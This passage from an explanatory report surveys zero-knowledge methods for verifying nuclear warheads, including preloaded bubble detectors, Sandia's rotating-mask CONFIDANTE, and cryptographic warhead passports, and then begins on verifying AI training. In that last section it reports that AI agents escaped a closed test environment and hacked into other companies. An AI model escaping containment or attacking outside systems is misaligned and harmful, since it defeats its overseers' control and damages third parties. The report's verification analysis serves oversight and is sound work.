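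The protocol shows only that the items are the same. If a host brought ten empty containers and ten blank sets of detectors, every test would pass. The inspector therefore needs some other reason to trust that at least one item is a real warhead, and the panel saw no way to avoid this.

Every template method needs a trusted warhead at the start, but the Princeton protocol needs it at every inspection. An older Sandia device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System, keeps a recorded measurement of the reference item behind an information barrier, so the parties can seal the record and don't need the reference warhead at later inspections. Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017) point out in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol* that a single exposure uses up the Princeton protocol's preload. The parties therefore have to keep the reference warhead under chain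 of custody between inspections.

The Princeton group proposes taking the reference item from a deployed missile, since a host is unlikely to put fakes on missiles it relies on. The panel objected that the host could have installed a fake there to serve as the reference. It suggested that the inspector draw several warheads from a large missile field and check that they all match.

The panel left the numbers for later research, but a simple case shows how much the extra draws help. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the warheads in the field are identical hoaxes, that the inspector draws *m* of them at random, and that her comparison never misses a mismatch. A mixture of real warheads and hoaxes would fail, so she is fooled only if every warhead she draws is a hoax:

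P(fooled) = *f*<sup>*m*</sup>

If half the warheads are hoaxes, the host has about a 3 percent chance of fooling the inspector over five draws. To have an even chance, it would need hoaxes on 87 percent of its missiles, which would leave it with very few working weapons in the field.

This works well for warhead types that are still on missiles, but it does not help with a type that exists only in storage. Earlier treaties left out stored warheads, among others. Each type also needs its own reference item. If a seal on the reference item breaks, the inspector can draw a replacement item only while that type remains deployed.

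### Errors that reveal the image

The protocol hides the design only if each item receives exactly the agreed dose of neutrons. Let *μ* be the number of bubbles that the item should add at one position, and let the dose be wrong by a fraction *δ*. The detector then ends up with an average of

(*N*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*) + (1 + *δ*)*μ* = *N*<sub>max</sub> + *δμ*

The error term is proportional to *μ*, so the detectors show a faint copy of the secret radiograph. In the panel's extreme case, the exposure is zero, so *δ* is −1 and the inspector sees the whole preload, *N*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*.

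Smaller errors reveal the same image more slowly. Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and the item adds 400 bubbles at one position and 700 at another. A dose 5 percent too high brings the averages to 1,020 and 1,035. Each reading varies by about 32, so one inspection would not reveal the difference. But if the error is the same every time, averaging about 80 inspections would reveal the difference at three standard deviations. With an error of 1 percent, it would take about 2,000 inspections. An inspector who combined readings from neighbouring detectors would need fewer.

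Misalignment has a similar effect. If an item sits slightly to one side of where the host assumed, the boundaries between its thick and thin parts appear as edges with too many or too few counts. Bubble detectors are especially vulnerable because the position of each bubble within the tube can reveal detail finer than the width of the detector.

The panel suggested monitoring the dose with a separate detector. It also suggested that the host keep the used detectors and the results, so that inspectors could not combine data from many inspections. That would work only if inspectors could not write down or remember what they saw, and the panel notes that letting an inspector see information is generally considered equivalent to handing it over.

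The panel's most thorough proposal was to tip all the detectors into a box before anyone counts them, much like the shuffling the Princeton group proposed in 2013. An item would still fail if even one detector's count were inconsistent with *N*<sub>max</sub>. The panel was unsure whether the spread of the pooled counts could also be sensitive.

Marleau and Krentz-Wee later simulated the worst case, in which the inspector sees every count in the preload but none of the positions. They modelled a neutron camera with 1,600 pixels pointed at a hollow rectangle of radioactive material. The roughly 230 pixels with more than 6,400 counts were those in the image of the rectangle. The number of these pixels revealed the object's apparent size, and their counts revealed its total activity. An inspector with some idea of the shape could then have tested a list of likely designs. Marleau and Krentz-Wee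 concluded that they could not recommend sharing the preload counts, even without positions.

Pooling therefore hides an item's layout but not its size or activity. A correct exposure of a genuine item reveals neither, because every detector has the same average count. If an exposure were missed, the pooled counts would reveal as much as those in the simulation.

### Showing that a hoax fails

An inspector also needs to know that the equipment can reject an item, and the panel thought any verification system would have to demonstrate this. But in the Princeton protocol a mismatch reveals part of the preload, so the host cannot safely stage a mismatch with a preload made for a real warhead.

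The panel suggested that the inspector bring an object of her own that should fail the test, and include it among the items she can choose from. It did not settle how the parties could share the result without leaking secrets.

A safer option would be to rehearse with two unclassified objects and a preload made for one of them. The inspector could then watch the other object fail the test without risking any secrets. A rehearsal would not prove that the detectors still worked when the host used them on warheads, but the later Princeton procedure largely addresses this problem by letting the inspector reset and recheck used detectors.

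Neither measure deals with a host that wants to fail. In cryptography the prover always tries to convince the verifier, but a state might fail a test deliberately, to threaten others or keep them guessing. The panel gives the example of Saddam Hussein, who said he had wanted Iraq's neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons.

### The cost of repetition

A computer can run a simple zero-knowledge proof in a few seconds, so extra rounds add almost no time. With warheads, each round requires fresh preloads, new exposures and another count. The panel expected a single measurement to take tens of minutes to hours, and doubted that anyone would make many more than a few tens of measurements per item.

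When the inspector compares one declared item with the reference item, a cheating host has a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in each round. Reaching 99 percent confidence takes seven rounds, or 14 exposures. Testing nine declared items one at a time therefore takes 126 exposures.

The panel asked how much faster it would be to test ten items together, and how a host would then cheat. Philippe's group later worked out a formula by which a cheating host has at most a 1 in 10 chance of going undetected in such a round, if the measurement never misses a mismatch. Two rounds, with 20 exposures in total, therefore give 99 percent confidence. Testing in batches avoids many of the exposures otherwise needed, although every additional angle or neutron energy adds more.

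### Convincing someone who was not there

Other countries may suspect that the host and the inspector have colluded, so both parties may want to prove the result to outsiders. Cryptographic zero knowledge makes this difficult, because a record of the exchange convinces only the verifier. To illustrate this problem, the panel uses a proof in which Alice shows Bob that she knows the factors of a large number *N*.

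The proof uses square roots *modulo N*, which are numbers whose squares leave a given remainder when divided by *N*. They are easy to find for someone who knows the factors of *N* and very hard for anyone else. With *N* = 91, which is far too small for real use, a round could go as follows:

1. Bob picks 11, squares it to get 121, and sends Alice the remainder, 30.
2. Alice picks the random number 5. She sends Bob its square, 25, and the remainder of 30 × 25, which is 22.
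3. Bob asks for a square root of either 25 or 22. Say he picks 22.
4. Alice uses the factors to find a square root of 30, such as 24. She multiplies it by 5 and sends the remainder, 29.
5. Bob checks that 29² = 841 leaves a remainder of 22.

Someone who did not know the factors could prepare an answer to only one of Bob's two possible requests, so Bob would catch them half the time. Alice hides the 24 behind her random number because Bob could otherwise subtract his 11 from it and get 13, a factor of 91.

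If Bob now shows the record to a third person, John, the record proves nothing, because Bob could have made it up. He could have picked the 5 himself, written down 25 and 22, and answered with 5 × 11 = 55, whose square also leaves a remainder of 22. He does not need the factors, because he already knows that 11 is a square root of 30.

The record of a successful warhead inspection is no more convincing, since anyone can generate random numbers around *N*<sub>max</sub>. But instead of relying on the record, a third state could send observers or randomly assign the detectors itself. Because a successful test reveals nothing, the host would have little reason to object to additional observers. The risk is that a failed test could leak design information to a state without nuclear weapons.

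Sandia has also looked for evidence that is not secret. *Non-nuclear Component Signatures for Warhead Dismantlement Confirmation*, by Marleau, Johnson and colleagues, explores ways to confirm dismantlement that are less intrusive and more likely to produce data that states can share widely.

### Delayed choice without the preload

The panel's most useful finding was that the protocol combines two separate ideas, delayed choice and a preload that cancels the image. Each can be used without the other.

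Delayed choice is the part that most resembles a zero-knowledge proof. It gives the inspector some reason to trust a result even when the host owns and runs the equipment, and it works with any detector that is sensitive enough to tell the items apart. In 2010, MacArthur co-wrote a paper on random selection as a way to build confidence.

An ordinary information barrier could use the same method. The host might supply several barriers, each with a sealed template, and the inspector would assign them to the items at random. This would not catch a host that had rigged every barrier to show a green light, so the inspector would also need to test an object that should fail. With a barrier, she could safely watch that object fail because she would see only a red light.

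The preload could improve other template measurements. A match leaves a uniform result that both sides can examine, and the parties may be able to avoid digital electronics. But the preload alone does not stop a host from preparing a matching negative for every hoax, so the inspector needs some other assurance that the negative belongs to the reference item. The MIT systems provide that assurance by using the same secret object for both measurements while both sides watch it.

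### Sandia's rotating mask

Another drawback of preloading is that the detectors contain secrets before the inspection begins, so the inspector cannot examine them then. Marleau (2025), in the final report on a later Sandia detector called COGNIZANT, makes the same criticism of MIT's foils. Preloaded detectors and MIT's foils need no digital information barrier, but both still contain physical parts that the host has to hide.

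Marleau and Krentz-Wee first considered imaging two items live with two cameras and subtracting one image from the other. For identical items the average difference is zero everywhere, but the noise is larger where the counts are higher. If a pixel receives an average of 400 counts from each item, the difference has a standard deviation of √800, or about 28. For 700 counts it is about 37. An inspector could therefore recover the image from the size of the fluctuations. The Princeton preload avoids this because its noise and the item's noise always add up to the same amount.

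Their second design, CONFIDANTE, adds the two images instead and uses neutrons that the items themselves emit. A neutron detector sits at the centre of a rotating plastic cylinder with a pattern of holes. One half of the pattern is the inverse of the other, so each hole has solid plastic directly opposite. The parties place two items on opposite sides of the cylinder. Whenever the cylinder blocks neutrons from part of one item, it lets through neutrons from the corresponding part of the other.

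Divide both items into small patches. Let *a*<sub>*j*</sub> and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> be the rates at which neutrons from patch *j* of each item would reach the detector without the mask. Let *m*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*) be 1 if the mask is open towards patch *j* of the first item at the angle *θ*, and 0 if it is closed. Ignoring neutrons that leak through the plastic, the detector's count rate is

*R*(*θ*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*a*<sub>*j*</sub> *m*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*) + *b*<sub>*j*</sub>(1 − *m*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*))] = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *b*<sub>*j*</sub> + Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*a*<sub>*j*</sub> − *b*<sub>*j*</sub>) *m*<sub>*j*</sub>(*θ*)

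The first sum stays the same as the mask turns, while the second depends on the differences between the items and disappears if they match. A matching pair therefore produces a steady rate, apart from random noise, throughout the measurement. The host need not load any secret into the instrument, so in principle the inspector could operate it herself and see all the data. She could also place her own small neutron source nearby and check that the system locates it correctly while the two items cancel out.

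The steady rate reveals the total neutron output. If this total is secret, the host can put an additional source of undisclosed strength directly above or below the detector, where the mask does not affect it. The parties would have to agree on a maximum strength, because a very strong source could hide a real mismatch.

### Tests on plutonium oxide

Marleau and Krentz-Wee tested a prototype on californium sources at Sandia and on two hemispherical shells of plutonium oxide at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. They scored each run with the *Feynman-Y*, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, minus 1. It is 0 for a perfectly steady rate.

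| Items around the mask | Hours | Feynman-Y |
|---|---|---|
| One californium source | 20 | 5.31 |
| Two californium sources, opposite each other | 22 | 0.233 |
| Two californium sources, 2.5° out of line | 22 | 0.555 |
| Plutonium oxide sphere on one side only | 16.7 | 0.295 |
| Two plutonium oxide hemispheres, same orientation | 68.4 | 0.018 |
| Two plutonium oxide hemispheres, one turned by 90° | 48.4 | 0.229 |

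The matching hemispheres cancelled almost completely, but the matching californium sources scored about as high as the mismatched hemispheres. Marleau and Krentz-Wee attribute this mainly to a calibration error that put the sources about 0.75° out of line. The californium also produced many more counts, and the Feynman-Y for a given mismatch grows with the number of counts, so the parties would have to set a separate threshold for each type of item and length of measurement.

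Even for the hemispheres, no threshold could reliably pass matches and catch mismatches, because the scores for the two arrangements overlapped too much when the data were resampled 10,000 times. Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster's *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE* (2018) reports a clearer result from a different statistical test. After 25 hours, the matching pair was consistent with a steady rate (p = 0.17), while 15 hours were enough to reject the mismatched pair (p < 0.01).

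The tests also confirmed two of the panel's concerns. Marleau and Krentz-Wee could use the data on the misaligned californium sources to reconstruct an image showing where both sources were. The mismatched hemispheres produced an image of the difference between them. A failed test therefore still leaks information. Marleau and Krentz-Wee propose either not recording the mask's angle, which makes it impossible to reconstruct an image, or showing the inspector only a running score. Both options reduce the open access that was the design's main advantage.

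Krentz-Wee and Marleau, in *Sensitivity Studies for CONFIDANTE*, then moved a californium source along circles and squares of various sizes and compared the recordings in pairs. All eight mismatched pairs had p-values below 0.001. They treated any value below 0.1 as a mismatch, and by that standard three of the seven matching pairs would also have failed. A threshold of 0.01 would have sorted all 15 pairs correctly. In a separate test, they could not detect misalignments of 0.5° and 1° in the time available. This makes the system easier to use, but small misalignments might still become detectable over many inspections.

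The design itself also leaks information slowly. The images cancel exactly only if the detector is negligibly small. With a real detector, the rate dips briefly as the edge of a hole passes in front of it. Marleau warns that these dips could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many repeated measurements.

### From full access to two alarms

For the second prototype, the team replaced the cylindrical mask with a spherical one. *Application of Fast-neutron Time-encoded Imaging for Warhead Verification* (Krentz-Wee, 2020) reports that they 3D-printed it because a sphere would have been extremely hard to make by conventional methods. The new system could distinguish sources whose diameters differed by more than 5 centimetres. That is coarse for a warhead, since the imaginary pit in the MIT example is only twice that width.

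The inspection procedure that Sweany and colleagues tested in their twenty trials is much simpler than the one in the early experiments. A plain counter replaces the computer, and two alarms show whether the count has gone above or below agreed limits. According to Marleau, the inspectors first examine the open equipment and test it with a trusted neutron source, at a distance and mask position they choose. The host then sets the mask position, and the inspectors start the counter and check the alarms. The two sides repeat these steps for an agreed number of positions.

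The alarms hide the warheads' counts from the inspectors, so they are in effect a very small information barrier, though one far easier to check than a computer. The host chooses the mask positions during the comparison, and the inspectors only confirm that the position has changed. A cheating host could therefore favour positions where its hoax is hardest to detect. Letting the inspectors choose the positions would follow the panel's own advice about delayed choice.

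The mask does not remove the need for a trusted warhead either, because two identical hoaxes would cancel each other out. Marleau and colleagues suggest that the trusted warhead could come later. If item A matches item B now, and B matches a trusted warhead next year, then A was genuine. This would let inspections begin before the parties had agreed on a reference item. But they would have to keep B under chain of custody in the meantime, and small differences allowed in each comparison could add up over a longer series.

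Plutonium emits enough neutrons for this method, but uranium emits far fewer, so Sandia built COGNIZANT, a version that detects gamma rays. The Princeton group has instead proposed passing neutron beams through the two items and using a rotating mask of the same kind to compare the resulting images (Goldston and colleagues).

In August 2025 the Sandia team took both of its systems to Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons. The team measured two *nuclear explosive-like assemblies*, which contained the central part of a weapon design without the high explosives or electrical components. These were far more realistic than the objects in the earlier tests. Marleau reports that the team demonstrated a match and a mismatch, using neutrons and two ranges of gamma-ray energies.

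The team had planned to measure one object twice for the matching case if Pantex could not supply an identical pair. It had only two assemblies, so it presumably did this. If so, the test did not cover the small differences between separately built warheads or their containers, which Marleau (2017) had listed as an open problem in *CONFIDANTE Research Questions*.

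## Digital proofs about warheads and the link between data and object

A comparison like the one at Pantex can show that two items match, but an inspector also needs to know how many warheads the host has, where they are, and whether the container in front of her is the one she tested last year. Hosts keep this information in databases, and a computer can prove statements about a database without a detector or a neutron source.

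Perry and Zhukov (2025) built a prototype of such a system, described in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*. The prototype gives every warhead a digital "passport" and lets another state check that the entries follow the treaty's rules without reading them. Pomper and colleagues made these passports the basis of a wider plan for tracking warheads.

### What the host commits to

A passport is a chain of entries, and the host adds an entry whenever something happens to the warhead. Each entry records the time, the place, the warhead's status, the operation (such as transport or repair) and the people responsible. It also identifies parts that need regular replacement, such as tritium bottles and batteries. The other state receives only a commitment to each entry.

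The host makes the commitment with a *hash function*, which turns any data into a short string. In practice nobody can find two inputs that give the same string, or recover an unpredictable input from its string. The host adds a secret random value *r* to each field *x* before hashing it:

*h*<sub>*j*</sub> = *H*(*r*<sub>*j*</sub>, *x*<sub>*j*</sub>)

Without the random value, the inspector could hash every storage site on the agreed list and see which one fitted. The host then hashes the results in pairs until one string is left. For an entry with four fields, that string is

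*C* = *H*(*H*(*h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>), *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>))

Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree, and *C* is the commitment. If the second field is the location, the host can open only that field by revealing the location, its random value, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *H*(*h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub>). The inspector recomputes *C* and checks that it equals the string she received months earlier. The other three fields stay hidden.

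Each entry also contains the commitment to the same warhead's previous entry, so the host cannot rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain. These links are hidden too, so until the host opens some of them, the inspector cannot tell which commitments belong to the same warhead.

Because neither the United States nor Russia trusts the other's hash functions, the system runs an American and a Russian one side by side and joins the outputs. Perry and Zhukov argue that an attacker would have to break both, which is true for forgery because a false entry would have to match both outputs. But a single leaky function would be enough to expose the hidden data, since both functions process it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) mentions more complex combinations that keep every required property as long as one of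 the functions has it.

### What the zkSNARK proves

With each commitment the host sends a *zkSNARK* ("zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge"), a short proof that someone has correctly carried out a computation on hidden data. It is non-interactive because the host sends one message instead of answering a series of random challenges. It is called an argument because it is secure only against cheats with limited computing power. The version in the prototype also needs a one-time set-up, and anyone who kept the secret random values from that set-up could forge proofs.

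Let *u* be the new entry and *u*′ the one before it. The host proves that it knows a *u* and a *u*′ for which

Commit(*u*) = *C* and Rules(*u*′, *u*) = true

The rules came out of talks with retired American officials who had worked with both countries' inventory systems. Recorded times must move forward, and locations must be on an agreed list. A transfer of custody must involve two different people, at least on the American side. A journey must take a plausible time, such as 1 to 360 minutes for a trip to a missile at the base in Minot, North Dakota.

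An honest host will sometimes break a rule. Perry and Zhukov imagine a blizzard that delays a Russian train by 24 hours, so the journey takes longer than the treaty allows. Russia cannot produce the normal proof. Instead, it proves that it has marked the entry as an exception and opens the field that explains why. The United States can accept the explanation or take it to a joint commission.

Generating a proof took about 37 minutes on a rented cloud server, including preparation. The proof was 384 bytes long and took less than 25 milliseconds to check. Perry and Zhukov consider a treaty with 10,000 updates a day, which would need about 260 such servers running continuously, a small expense for a nuclear power. The team invented all the test records but tried to make them realistic.

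Each of the published rules covers one step in the life of one warhead, so the proofs do not show that a state is below a limit such as New START's 1,550. The inspector has to get the total from the commitments that the two sides exchange at the start and the links that the host opens later. A host could in principle prove a total with an additional proof.

### What an inspector can have opened

At agreed intervals, the inspector picks some commitments and asks to see particular fields. In one of Perry and Zhukov's examples, Russia challenges an American entry and learns that it records maintenance at Pantex. The United States also opens the link to the previous entry. Maintenance does not move a warhead, so Russia can infer that the warhead was already at Pantex in the previous entry. Russia can also infer from the rules that the warhead's status was already "inactive".

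An opened field can thus reveal something about fields that are still closed, and the host has to allow for this when agreeing to a number of challenges. Pomper and colleagues would also delay the release of data, probably by at least 30 days, so that nobody could use it to target a warhead on the road.

### Three warheads on paper

Suppose a host declares three warheads, A, B and C, at one storage site, but C does not exist. The host promises to dismantle one of the three within a year.

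1. The host makes up a history for C, with a tritium bottle, a battery and two custodians. It sends three commitments, which all look like random strings.
2. Some months later it records that a truck took C to the dismantlement plant in 20 hours, which is within the permitted range. The zkSNARK is valid because the entries obey the rules.
3. The inspector challenges the entry and asks for the location and the operation. The host opens both fields, and they match the commitment.
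4. The host records that C has been dismantled. On paper it has gone from three warheads to two, but it had two all along and has given up nothing.

Every digital check passes because the host committed to false but consistent data and answers each challenge from it. More challenges of the same kind would not help, and inspectors can detect the cheating only by examining the objects themselves.

Say the inspector visits before step 2 and asks to see one of the three warheads, which she picks at random on arrival. She has a 1 in 3 chance of asking for C. After three such visits, with a fresh choice each time, the chance that she has asked for it at least once is

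1 − (2/3)<sup>3</sup> = 19/27, or about 70 percent

She could also ask to see all three at once. The host might then put a third container with a hoax inside on the shelf, and she would need a radiation measurement to detect the hoax.

Pomper and colleagues quote a similar formula from the cryptographer Martin Hellman. If a fraction *X* of the data is fake, for instance because "there's really nothing there", the probability that *N* challenges detect none of the fakes is (1 − *X*)<sup>*N*</sup>. With 10 percent fakes and 20 challenges, this probability is 12 percent. The formula holds only if challenging a fake entry exposes it. A visit or a satellite image could expose a fake, but opening a commitment could not.

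### Tying the records to the warheads

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that their system depends on accurate data. They treat the two national inventory databases as correct, and argue that both states have good reasons to keep them so, because a state with false records could lose track of its own weapons and foreign intelligence might notice the inconsistencies. The first reason applies to the database the host itself uses, but it is much weaker for the data that goes into the passports, since a host could keep accurate records for itself and add one fictional warhead to the set it shows to others. In their abstract, Perry and Zhukov describe monitoring "without requiring intrusive physical inspections", but in their closing discussion they write that on-site inspections will have to complement the system.

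Pomper and colleagues try to link the data to the warheads with sensors. Attaching anything to a warhead would break safety rules, so they would put the sensors on the trucks, railcars, forklifts and doors that a warhead needs whenever it moves. The sensors store their data and do not transmit it. Inspectors read them later, or the host commits to the readings and uses a zkSNARK to prove that the readings match the passports. In the example, the host would then have to send a real truck on C's journey and open its doors at the right times, which makes the lie harder to carry out. However, a door sensor cannot confirm that the load was a warhead, and the sensors remain in the host's possession behind tamper-proof seals.

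A host could also cheat in the opposite way, by keeping a real warhead without a passport. No proof about the declared warheads can reveal it. Pomper and colleagues rely on satellites and inspections of suspect sites to find it, and expect the host to be caught eventually because hidden warheads also need transport and maintenance. With an illustrative 5 percent chance of detection per secret transfer, the host would more likely than not be caught after 14 transfers. Pomper and colleagues also describe a host that moves an undeclared warhead together with a declared one, so that both share a single passport history. To detect this, inspectors would need equipment that can count the warheads in a container.

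Philippe, Glaser and Felten found a way to make it riskier to hide sites. In their example, they divide North Korea into a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart. North Korea commits to an entry for every point, including those it says are empty. If the United States suspects a site, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens only that entry. Either the site is in the declaration and can wait for a later inspection, or North Korea has formally denied that it exists and has to let inspectors in to check.

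The commitment stops the host from changing its declaration once it knows where the inspectors want to go, but it does not make the declaration true. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) suggests that states commit to their inventories long before there is a treaty. These early commitments would later help show where a particular warhead came from.

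### A neural network for encrypted measurements

Another digital approach starts from a measurement of the warhead itself. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them and produces an encrypted answer. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (Turturica and Iancu, 2023) uses it to compare warheads by the resonance lines that MIT's foil method also relies on. A neural network takes the spectra of a reference item and an inspected item and scores their similarity.

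All the data came from simulations. In the full version, a beam scans each object at 900 points and eight detectors record the spectrum. Turturica and Iancu trained and tested the network on 100 invented objects, then tried it on variants of the Black Sea warhead that Kemp's group had used. It classified 93.8 percent of these pairs correctly, but they ran this test without encryption.

The full network was too large for the encryption software, which could handle only 7-bit numbers. The encrypted test therefore used a much smaller network and the spectrum from one detector at one point, so it could check composition but not shape. Turturica and Iancu ran the test 16 times on 34 pairs because the encryption adds noise that can change the answer.

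| Test on the Black Sea warhead | Encrypted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full scan, eight detectors | no | 93.8% |
| One point, one detector | no | 100% |
| One point, one detector | yes | 93.4% |

With encryption, the network never accepted a hoax, but it recognised only 77.5 percent of the genuine items. Its overall accuracy was higher because most of the pairs were hoaxes. Together, these figures imply that 160 of the 544 trials involved genuine items and that the network rejected 36 of those items. At that rate, a host with 25 genuine warheads would almost certainly face at least one false alarm. Turturica and Iancu expect an alarm to lead to a more thorough search, and think that software without the 7-bit limit would recognise more genuine items.

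The encryption protects the data only after the detector has recorded it. In this scheme, the host owns the measuring equipment, the inspector brings a warhead already known to be genuine, and an independent authority owns the network and sees only encrypted spectra. Turturica and Iancu assume that nobody tampers with anything between measurement and analysis, but such tampering is most of what an inspector worries about. Rigged equipment could store the spectrum of a genuine warhead and encrypt it again while a hoax was in the beam, and the network would then correctly find a match.

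Both sides may run test measurements first, but equipment that checks the clock, like the device in the experiment by Vavrek's group, would pass them. The host also has reason to worry, because without a secret foil or filter in the beam, the detector records the raw spectrum. The two sides then again argue about who gets to examine the detector's electronics, as with an ordinary information barrier.

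### The logical layer and the physical layer

To keep track of assumptions like these, Fisch and colleagues divide every protocol into a *logical layer*, which mathematicians can prove secure, and a *physical layer*, which contains everything people do with objects and instruments.

In the logical layer, an imaginary clerk carries out each physical operation perfectly. For example, when someone puts marbles into a bucket and seals it, the clerk writes down the number of marbles, who put them in and who is holding the bucket, and refuses to tell anyone else the number. Real seals can be broken, so the clerk also accepts a command to force the bucket open. Whoever gives the command learns the number, but the clerk identifies that person to everyone.

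With such clerks, the protocol consists only of messages and random choices, and a proof about it can be as rigorous as any in cryptography. The result holds in the real world if each real operation behaves like its clerk. For the bucket, that means nobody can look inside without leaving a visible trace. The proof reduces the security of the whole inspection to a list of such conditions, which engineers have to test one at a time.

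The list also has to be complete. Fisch and colleagues assume that anything the parties might do outside the listed operations is either harmless or obviously cheating, and they point out that this is a physical assumption and "not a formal mathematical notion". The proof for bubble detectors, for instance, does not cover measuring the radioactivity left in them after use. Similarly, a litmus test can show whether a solution is acidic without revealing how acidic, but the parties have to destroy the paper afterwards because traces of the solution remain on it.

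### A DNA test with seals

In their most detailed example, a defence laboratory wants to convince the police that a suspect's DNA does not match DNA from a crime scene, without revealing either profile.

1. The two sides together fill one tube with the suspect's DNA and another with DNA from the crime scene. The laboratory puts a seal with a unique random pattern on each tube, and the police cover the seals.
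2. The police secretly pick a tube and hand it over.
3. The laboratory checks that the seal is intact, opens the tube without uncovering the pattern, and analyses the DNA. It writes down which sample it thinks it has, and seals the answer.
4. The police uncover the pattern on the tube.
5. The laboratory checks that the pattern is one of its own, and only then opens its answer.

If the profiles differ, the laboratory is always right. If they are the same, it has to guess and is wrong half the time, so a matching suspect has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten rounds. The police learn nothing from an honest laboratory, because they already know which tube they picked. The seals stop them from slipping in a third person's DNA and learning about it from the laboratory's answer.

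All of this is provable in the logical layer, but the proof assumes that nobody can forge a seal, that samples from one person always look the same, and that samples with different profiles can always be told apart. If the DNA from the crime scene had partly decayed, the laboratory could recognise it by the decay, and a guilty suspect would pass every round. The proof would still be correct, but its second assumption would be false. Someone also has to watch the suspect give the sample, because the protocol only covers what is in the tubes.

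The example also shows how a physical proof differs from a digital one. In an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the prover knows something that the verifier does not, such as the factors of a number. In the example, the police could analyse the suspect's DNA themselves if they were allowed to. An inspector could likewise measure a warhead herself if the host gave her free access to it.

### Devices that do not survive the inspection

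The 2014 paper left open whether every physical property has a zero-knowledge proof. *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2015) gives a very general answer for parties who can destroy their equipment. A *disposable circuit* is a cheap piece of hardware that the parties use for one computation and then destroy completely, along with any secrets it has picked up. With such circuits, two parties can compute any function of their physical inputs without either learning more than one bit beyond the result. A cheat may gain that bit by making the procedure stop or continue depending on the other side's secret. The theorem holds however much computing power the cheat has, provided the destruction leaves nothing readable behind.

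The inspector-supplied information barrier that Philippe and colleagues propose is also a one-time device. The host takes custody of it in the inspector's presence, may calibrate it, and measures the warheads while the inspector watches. The host then commits to the sealed results and keeps the barrier, which it may test to destruction before releasing the results. Those tests can include repeating the measurement.

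During the measurement, the barrier sits in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. Any parts the host supplies should be simple and analog, such as a detector crystal, so that the inspector can check them afterwards. A rigged barrier could then leak a secret only through its pass or fail light. If the light really showed whether the warhead held more than four kilograms of plutonium, the host would have to discover this during its tests.

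The commitment prevents the host from turning a fail into a pass, but the host can still refuse to open it. A host whose hoax had failed could falsely claim to have found a hidden circuit in the barrier, and it might already have destroyed the barrier, which would have disproved the claim. The parties would need a rule for such cases, perhaps that an unopened result counts as a fail. But an inspector with a dishonest barrier could then force an honest host to choose between leaking a secret and failing.

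### Where the mathematics stops

A digital message can sometimes carry evidence about a distant object. *Virtual proofs of reality and their physical implementation* describes experiments in which a prover convinced a remote verifier of an object's temperature, position or destruction. The verifier had prepared each object and given it to the prover beforehand. An inspector could perhaps leave such an object on a container, but it would provide evidence only about itself. She would still have to establish what was in the container and that nobody had moved the object to another container.

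In the passport scheme, an official links the data to the warhead by typing an entry into the database. The zkSNARK shows that the host knows a *u* that matches *C* and satisfies the rules. The treaty also requires *u* to describe a warhead accurately, which no computation on *u* can show. In the encrypted comparison, the detector makes the link between object and data when it turns a photon into a number. Both steps happen on the host's side, where the inspector cannot check them.

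The Princeton protocol also needs a link between data and object, because its proof assumes that the bubbles in a tube measure the neutrons that came through the item. But the inspector helps make that link. She decides which detectors go behind which item, monitors the beam, and can test the detectors afterwards.

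## Zero-knowledge proofs of AI training and what they leave open

A digital proof about a warhead can cover only its records, because the warhead is a physical object. But training an AI model is entirely computation, so a proof can in principle cover the activity that an agreement would limit.

Interest in such checks grew in the second half of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, mainly asked Washington to back international work on tools that could "deliberately pace" the automation of AI development (quoted in Willison 2026). A country that slowed down would want to know that its rivals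 had done the same. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments' statements mention talks but not inspections (ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). In the latest step, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the launch of the dialogue in November (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)).

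### What the host has to hide

The most valuable secret is the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and determine what the model does. Someone who steals a warhead design still needs plutonium, but someone who copies the weights can run the model on any suitable computer.

The training data is often secret too, partly because models can memorise and leak sensitive examples. The model's design and the settings of the training run are often trade secrets as well. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that earlier proofs of training did not protect them, because those proofs encoded the training procedure in their public part.

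A state may also want to hide what a model is for. An inspector who learned that a data centre was training a model on radar images would discover a military programme without seeing the model's weights. Ideally she would learn only that the host had kept to the agreed rule, such as a limit on the computing used to train one model. The European Union's AI Act already uses such a threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to identify models that need closer supervision, but it relies on companies to report their own figures.

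### What the host commits to

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way to check such a limit. The design covers *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large dataset.

Pre-training repeats one step perhaps 100,000 times. In each step, the computers run a batch of examples through the model's layers and measure the error. They then work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error (*backpropagation*) and adjust all the weights slightly. The host would prove that it carried out these steps with the dataset, starting weights and model design it had committed to, and that the total number of operations stayed below the limit.

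Let *S* be a complete description of one training step, *W*<sub>0</sub> the starting weights and *D* the dataset. Before training, the host publishes

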